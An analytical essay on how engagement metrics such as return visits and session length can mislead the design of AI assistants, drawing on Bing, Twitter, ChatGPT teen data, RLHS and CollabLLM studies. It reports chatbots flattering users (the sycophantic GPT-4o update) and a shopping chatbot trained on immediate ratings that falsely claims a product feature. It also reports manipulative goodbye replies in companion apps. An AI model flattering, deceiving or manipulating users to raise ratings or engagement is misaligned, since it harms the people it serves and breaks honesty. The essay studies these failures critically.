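OpenAI used similar reasoning in an August 2025 post, which treated whether people came back, rather than how long they spent, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. It argued that people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe long term. It also pointed out that its agent can book a doctor's appointment while the user is away from the app, so time spent would be a poor measure of how much it had helped. The post gives no figures for how many people did what they came for, or for how closely this matched whether they came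 back.

### Bing's profitable fault

An accident at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, shows why a company might prefer return visits to other measures of use. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked relevant compared with the bad results.

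Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so by those standards the bug was a triumph. To find a better measure, the researchers split the number of queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

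An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so the total number of queries depends on sessions per user and queries per session. Suppose each user has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. If worse results push queries per session up to 2.4, the total rises to 24. If users then get frustrated and cut back to eight sessions, it falls to 19.2, but a short test could end before that happens.

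The number of queries per session is also ambiguous, because a fall could mean that people found the answer faster or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues recommend reducing it only if people still complete their tasks. They want sessions per user to rise, because satisfied users come back more often, and they made that metric a key part of the score Bing used to judge experiments.

The same applies to chat. A user who has to write "no, the other one" three times sends more messages, but probably won't look forward to the next session. In the experiments on companion apps, manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people chatting longer but made them more likely to say they would stop using the app.

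The bug is stronger evidence against counting queries than for counting sessions. Kohavi and colleagues don't say in their account whether sessions per user fell, and they describe the link between a better experience and more users as an assumption. Searchers can also see that a page of results is useless, whereas someone who gets bad advice from an assistant may not find out for months, if ever.

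### Potato chips and salad

Companies often infer what people value from how people behave. OpenAI, for example, noted that requests for information and advice made up about half of ChatGPT messages, were growing, and got high ratings. It concluded that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. It can go wrong when people do things they would rather not do.

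*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to a party where a guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

Their model describes someone looking through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. The user has considered preferences, which the researchers treat as the user's real ones, and impulses, which can keep the user there regardless. Four numbers describe a visit:

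- $v$ is the average value of an item while the user is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the same time.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the user is still interested.
- $p$ is the chance that an item triggers an impulse to see another. The researchers call this "moreishness".

The visit has two phases. In the first, the user is still interested and gains $v - W$ from each item, for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps going for as long as the impulses last, an average of $p/(1-p)$ more items, and loses $W$ on each. The expected length $T$ and net value $S$ of a visit are therefore

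$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Impulses can prolong a visit but don't lead the user to start one. The user correctly predicts how the whole visit will go, then decides on considered grounds whether to visit, and stays away if $S$ would be negative.

Suppose $v$ is 2, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.9, so the user stays interested for ten items on average. The platform then makes its content more moreish without making it any better:

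| Moreishness ($p$) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions get longer as their value falls, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case, the user gets no net value at the level of moreishness that produces the longest sessions. In the example, that happens when $p$ is about 0.91 and the average session is 20 items long.

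A platform could also reach 20 items by making its content more interesting. If $p$ is 0 and $q$ rises to 0.95, the session again lasts 20 items, but the user gains 20 from it. Someone who saw only the session lengths couldn't tell these two platforms apart.

Content can also become more enjoyable as it becomes more moreish. If $v$ rises to $2 + 0.4p$ in the same example, the user's gain grows from 10 to 11 as moreishness rises from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at about 0.93. Longer sessions are therefore a good sign over the first half of that range and a bad sign over most of the rest.

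Unlike the users in this model, chat users have to type something to get another reply. That takes more effort than letting the next video play, and the extra effort probably helps them. But an assistant removes much of it by ending each answer with a tempting offer that the user can accept by typing "yes".

### What a return does and doesn't tell us

The model supports OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent. Users can stay longer on impulse, but they return only if they decide that another visit is worthwhile.

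A single return shows only that the user expects to gain something. In the table, the user returns to both the version worth 10 and the version worth 1. If people are busier on some days than on others, though, the better version would have a higher return rate over many days. For example, if $W$ rises from 1 to 1.1 on a busy day, the first version is still worth 9, but the second is worth −0.9, so the user opens only the first.

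That argument works only if the assistant does not affect $W$, and it may. At $W = 1$, the user in the last row of the table stays away. If the user loses touch with friends and $W$ falls to 0.6, the visit becomes worth 2.6 and the user comes back, although the assistant is no better than before. If the assistant contributed to that loss, the harm it did would have raised its return rate.

Learning can make people less likely to come back. A student who understands fractions after three evenings with a good tutor has less need of a fourth, while one who copied the answers will be stuck again next week. The Turkish students who used GPT Base as a crutch had a reason to return to it before every set of problems. The trial didn't measure whether they did, but if they did, a company that judged the two tutors by return visits could prefer the worse one.

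Users may also be wrong about what helps them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people can predict the value of a visit, and flattery undermines this assumption. In the trial by Cheng and colleagues, people who had discussed a conflict with an approving chatbot were more willing to use it again and less willing to make amends. They seem to have thought they had received good advice. An impulse to keep chatting doesn't explain the result, because every conversation lasted eight rounds. OpenAI employees said the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well in tests partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily.

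People can return on impulse, such as when a notification arrives during a dull meeting. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness doesn't fully capture addiction, because it leaves out how past use changes what people want later.

Return rates also depend on how often people need help. Sessions per user suit a search engine because people search the web most days, but they decide whether to leave a job only every few years. An assistant that was extremely helpful with that decision but mediocre at recipes would have a poor weekly return rate, and Meta's label for users who return within six hours would miss most of the assistant's value.

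### What Twitter users said they wanted

One way to check whether people want what they use is to ask them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it. For each participant, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

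Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (by 0.18). The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's A/B tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so they spent more time there but said they wanted the tweets only slightly more.

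Readers felt happier after seeing the ranked tweets, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to improve readers' mood in all four respects, because platforms test their rankings for how well they retain users. The result gives reason not to assume that whatever keeps users is also good for their mood, although the study didn't measure whether participants came back.

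Asking people what they want creates its own problems. When the researchers picked the ten tweets each participant had rated highest, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. An assistant trained on what users say they want might likewise become more pleasant by disagreeing with them less.

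The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A feed is also very different from an assistant, because it selects from what other people have written, usually without a request, while an assistant answers a question the user chose to ask. Users have more control over the subject of a chat, so I expect a smaller gap between what they use and what they want, but they have much less control over whether the assistant flatters them or leaves out an inconvenient point. The Twitter study is a good reason to ask users about their conversations, but we can't tell from it how large the gap would be.

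### Subscriptions and advertising

A company's reasons for wanting people back depend partly on how it makes money. Someone who pays $20 a month brings in $20 whether they send ten messages or a thousand, and each message uses computing power that the company has to pay for. A company that earned all its money from subscriptions would want people to find the assistant worth renewing, but would have little reason to keep them talking. This partly supports OpenAI's claim that its goals match its users'. But a subscriber may renew out of habit or dependence, or forget to cancel, and a company also wants its free users to come back often enough to consider paying.

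Advertising gives a company a more direct interest in increasing use, because each extra query is another chance to show an advert. OpenAI's statement of August 2025 mentioned only subscriptions, but the company has since introduced advertising in ChatGPT. Bing's bug illustrates the objection to advertising, because it raised revenue by making the search engine worse.

A company that sells adverts can set limits on them. When Bing tested adverts with extra links, revenue rose but its measures of user engagement got worse, probably because the adverts took up more space. Bing then reduced the average number of adverts per query, which restored those measures and still left a gain of tens of millions of dollars a year. But such a safeguard protects only what the company measures. A company that measures return visits could miss adverts that made an assistant's advice subtly worse, as long as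 people kept coming back.

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic makes a plausible argument against advertising in Claude, based on the incentives it would create. Showing how much those incentives matter in practice would require comparing assistants that differ only in whether adverts pay for them, and measuring something other than how much people use them.

Doing without adverts wouldn't solve the whole problem. The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model aims only to make its users happy, not to make a profit, but it still harms them because it judges their happiness by their behaviour. ChatGPT had no adverts in April 2025, when OpenAI launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

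### Teenagers' time on ChatGPT

In October 2026, OpenAI published its first figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT, in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Technology companies were under pressure over children's use of their products. In August, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children.

According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, fewer than 2% of teenagers chat for more than three hours without stopping. The low average is reassuring about the typical teenager, but it can hide heavy use by a few. If 98 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and two spend 200 minutes, the average is still under 14 minutes. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users of all ages, so even a small percentage could be many people.

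OpenAI also said that when a reminder to take a break appeared in a teenager's conversation, the user paused or stopped within five minutes nearly half the time. It presents this as a sign that reminders work, but some of those users would probably have stopped without one. If 12% of the long conversations still going ended each minute without a reminder, 47% would end within five minutes. OpenAI could measure the effect of reminders by withholding them from a random group of users. The wording may matter as well, since the reminder that OpenAI showed in August 2025 had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which mentions stopping.

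Long sessions can be worthwhile. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that over 80% of the teenagers who had sessions longer than three hours had made at least one request related to learning. But a single homework question would count a teenager in that 80%, whatever else they did. In one week, nearly 1.2 million teenagers used interactive pictures that explain maths and science, and more than 180,000 used Study Mode, which guides students through a problem step by step. These figures show that many teenagers use ChatGPT to study, but they don't measure how much those teenagers learn.

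OpenAI also said that users with access to ChatGPT for Teens, the version it launched in August, sent more messages about education. If it compared the same teenagers before and after the launch, the start of the school year could explain much of the increase.

### A separate dispute over safety alerts

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, published a critical report, mainly about safety, on the same day as OpenAI's figures. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers describe discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. None of these accounts triggered an alert to the parent. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that four alerts did arrive in wider testing, all from accounts with longer histories.

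OpenAI disputes the findings. It told the testers that accounts must be linked for three hours before alerts can arrive, but Common Sense Media says some of its accounts had been linked long enough. OpenAI was still contesting the method in November, in a statement to Marketplace reported in *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026). The institute's funders include technology companies and, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the OpenAI Foundation, though this funding evidently didn't lead to a favourable review.

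We can't tell from the dispute over alerts whether teenagers spend too long on ChatGPT. An assistant could have perfect alerts and still waste their evenings, or it could fail to send an urgent alert to the parent of a teenager who uses it for five minutes a week.

The report also found that students can skip Study Mode's tutoring by choosing "Show me the answer". That option may keep impatient students from leaving for another assistant, but it also lets them avoid the work that would teach them something. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article, testers noticed that ChatGPT for Teens rarely asked the kind of follow-up question that prolongs a chat, though it still used other phrases that invited users to stay. Fewer such questions could reduce the pressure to continue, but could also leave a teenager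 who is thinking something through with less help, depending on which questions OpenAI removed.

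## Can the missing activities be measured, or protected without a measure?

To find out whether teenagers lost anything when ChatGPT asked them fewer follow-up questions, OpenAI would need to know what those questions had done for them. A company can try to collect this evidence and train on it. It can also accept that some activities will never have a reliable measure and protect them in other ways, such as by letting testers block a launch.

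Scoring is sometimes easy to improve. For example, deducting points for errors on factual questions encourages a model to express uncertainty. A conversation about someone's career is harder to score because its results appear later, outside the conversation.

### Asking again later

A month after the forty-minute conversation about the job, the company could ask the user what they decided and whether the conversation had helped. It would have a record of the decision the user made on the walk, which none of the original metrics captured.

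Following up with users is practical, at least over a week. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compares people who had one chatbot session to people who only filled in surveys. Immediately afterwards, 61.7% of the chatbot group and 19.3% of the others reported a sudden insight. Seven days later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8% among those who replied. Researchers can wait longer if they have records to consult. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) followed patients for three to six months after some of them received a chatbot for a medical visit. The chatbot no longer affected how often patients sought care, but it still affected the tests they had.

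Most users of a chat assistant have no such records, and many won't answer a survey. Suppose an assistant helps 600 of 1,000 people, and 20% of those it helped reply, compared with 10% of the rest. The company gets 120 good reports and 40 bad ones, so it measures a success rate of 75% when the true rate is 60%. If a new version annoys the other 400 so much that only 5% of them reply, the measured rate rises to 86%, even though the assistant still helps only 600 people.

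The company also has to ask the right question. If it asks only whether users took the assistant's advice, it may count advice that didn't help them as a success. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships and later reported following its advice. According to the title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper, cited in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), the advice did not improve their well-being.

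*Learning through Discernment* suggests learning from later actions instead, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking. People who are too polite to complain will still return a bad product. But this works only if the consequence happens inside a system the company can see, and a user who resigns from a job does so elsewhere.

### Simulating the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to get the benefit of hindsight without having to wait for it. They built an imaginary shop where a chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. If the chatbot falsely says a television has 8K resolution, the customer leaves happy, so training on immediate ratings rewards the false claim.

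In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television they bought isn't 8K. An evaluator judges the conversation only after seeing this outcome, and the chatbot trains on those judgements. For the training data, a Llama model played the customer and the evaluator and also simulated the outcomes.

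The researchers scored a customer's benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their benefit fell below zero. This is a clear case of proxy failure, although the ratings came from software.

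The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants decided what to buy and then rated the chatbot. Only after that did buyers learn whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
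| Regret rate (based on returns) | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test of immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots. However, the purchases were imaginary, and participants chose from a few set questions and received prewritten answers.

Hindsight can mislead too. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so if a chatbot talked everyone out of buying, no one would later be disappointed. The user with the job offer closed the window undecided, so a model would have no action to simulate the consequences of. If the user had resigned, the model would have had to invent a year at the new employer without a table of facts to check. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give the assistant no reason to mislead people, because nothing it says to the user affects the simulated outcome. But a simulator that consistently overestimated how well new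 jobs turn out would still train the assistant to recommend leaving.

Asking real users later has a weakness for the same reason. If someone has talked to the assistant every day since resigning, it may have told them many times that the decision was brave, and the survey would partly record the assistant's opinion.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

A clarifying question often looks worse than an answer until the user replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi dealt with this by waiting for one more exchange. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations and to tasks such as writing and coding. For each possible reply, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The software scores each continuation and gives the reply the average score, which is roughly

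$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda n,\,1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures how close the result is to a reference solution, $n$ is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

In a trial with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. One participant praised the trained assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Ratings of single replies tend to miss whether an assistant prompts new ideas or challenges the user. But the participants were paid and had to continue for at least eight turns, so they couldn't leave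 early if the assistant's questions irritated them.

Some of the trained model's clarifying questions were unnecessary. On a separate test set, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. If a needless clarifying question is as bad as a missing one, the trained model is better only when at least a third of requests are ambiguous. If a tenth are ambiguous, it behaves correctly 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the original.

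The reward also has loopholes. The length penalty stops growing once it reaches 1, so an assistant could then prolong a conversation without further penalty and perhaps earn a better engagement rating. In the researchers' tests, conversations got shorter, but engagement is again part of the target.

A more basic problem is that the simulated user's goal is fixed before the conversation starts. In the writing task, the goal was an existing article, and the score depended on how closely the final text resembled it. An assistant that helped the user find a better argument than the original author's could lose points. Suppose the person with the job offer first asked for a resignation letter, then realized through the assistant's questions that they really wanted a different manager. A reward based on the letter would count that conversation as a failure.

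Researchers have begun to account for users' changing goals. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks in which the user's goal changes partway through, but the researchers wrote each sequence of goals in advance. *OnGoal* (2025) describes software that keeps a list of the user's goals and updates it after each message. The paper defines a goal as a question, request, offer or suggestion that the assistant should respond to, so the software could record "write the letter" but might miss a doubt that the user hasn't yet put into words.

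The simulated users may also be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds them wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than real customers. To test how much this matters, Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and compared them in a study with 283 people (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026). The copy trained with a role-playing model earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time. They preferred the copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages 58% of the time.

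In automated tests, the more realistic simulator helped most with open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and made no significant difference in maths or coding. Realism therefore seems to matter most for the kind of use that ordinary metrics already measure badly. Wu and colleagues got good results from a role-playing simulator, though with different models, tasks and rewards. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) goes further by training simulated users to rate each reply as they go. Those ratings could show when a conversation goes wrong, but they would be another proxy that needs checking against real people.

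### Letting testers stop a launch

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

This veto would let a tester delay a release without recording anything about any user's conversation. For example, a tester who talked to a new version about leaving a job might notice that it gave a verdict too quickly, and could hold the release until someone found out why. The testers' unease about GPT-4o suggests that such impressions are useful, but it doesn't show that a veto would have worked, because somebody would still have had to act on a vague feeling.

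Vetoes also block some good updates. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers object to 8 of those and to 18 of the 90 good ones. The company would block 26 updates, 18 of them by mistake. That might be acceptable when a bad update reaches every user within two days, but users would wait longer for improvements.

Judgement without a measure can also hide bias. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers and says their work involves taste. If they all disliked small talk, they could block a warmer assistant that many users would find comforting, and the company would have no figures to help it notice the mistake. A company could reduce this risk by asking testers to write down any fault they suspect and then checking for it in a larger sample of conversations. This would turn some of their impressions into measurements the company could reuse at the next launch.

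### Writing the principles down

A developer can also describe how an assistant should behave and train it on the description. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to avoid encouraging excessive engagement or reliance, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but that is different if they have said they want to improve.

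OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits the company to optimising replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" allows for time that does benefit users, but someone then has to decide which time that is.

These documents are used to train models. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of Anthropic's text before it was published, and that Anthropic confirmed using the text in training. According to Fortune (2026), the model is trained by criticising and revising its own replies according to the principles.

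Using a principle in training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 called for assistants to act like a "firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise. About two months later, OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o. The training rewards and the launch decision had favoured other behaviour.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) provides some evidence of improvement since then. Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and two later models 84% and 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, which may have raised its own score, although people checked the grading guides. The older models were at a disadvantage because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained them. The test doesn't measure how much of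 the improvement came from the written rules, and short prompts can't detect reliance that builds up over months.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how they make models follow model specs and how well the models do so. That would help outsiders hold a company to its promises. But once a company trains models to score well on a compliance test, the score becomes another proxy, and it could improve while behaviour outside the test stays the same.

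### Who decides what is good for the user?

A written principle would change the assistant's conversation with the person who has the job offer. OpenAI plans for ChatGPT to help people think such decisions through. That suits someone who has just started thinking, but someone who has already thought for three months and wants a second opinion may find it evasive.

A company can't easily tell these two people apart, and it may not know better than either of them what they need. OpenAI acknowledges this danger in a different context, saying that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality for everyone. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that first raises ethical questions breaks the Spec. OpenAI therefore wants its assistant to encourage reflection in the boyfriend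 case but not in the tobacco case. Both positions are defensible, since the tobacco user didn't ask whether to start the business, but where to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

Anthropic relies on judgement more openly. It generally prefers cultivating good values in Claude to giving it strict rules, because rules can't cover every case, and it admits that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. Its test is what a person would endorse on reflection, which at least applies the user's own standards rather than the company's. But the assistant has to guess what the user would endorse, often from a few lines of text.

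A separate study mode makes it easier to tell which users want to learn, because they choose to switch it on. The Turkish maths trial is good evidence that tutoring instructions can change what people learn, but its students were supervised, so they had less chance to avoid the effort than people who can switch the mode off.

A similar mode for decisions would also help with measurement. The company could compare versions of the assistant on those conversations alone, instead of mixing them with millions of requests for recipes. The mode would still miss people who don't know at the start that they need to think, such as someone who opens the assistant to write a resignation letter.

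### Optimising less hard

A company can keep an imperfect metric but optimize for it less strongly, as Meta did when it set a 65% ceiling on its reward model's win rates. If a company has ten versions to choose from and return rate has a correlation of −0.3 with useful questions, always shipping the version with the highest return rate lowers useful questions by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Picking at random from the five versions with the highest return rates lowers them by an average of only 0.22, but gives up about half of the improvement in return rate.

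The company could let testers choose among those five instead of picking one at random. A version that was good at helping people think about their jobs could then be chosen even if it ranked fourth for return visits.

However, gentler optimisation doesn't always reduce the damage in proportion. At Meta, putting less weight on hearts prevented the needless goodbyes but not the loss of follow-up questions. The researchers knew about that loss because they had counted the questions.
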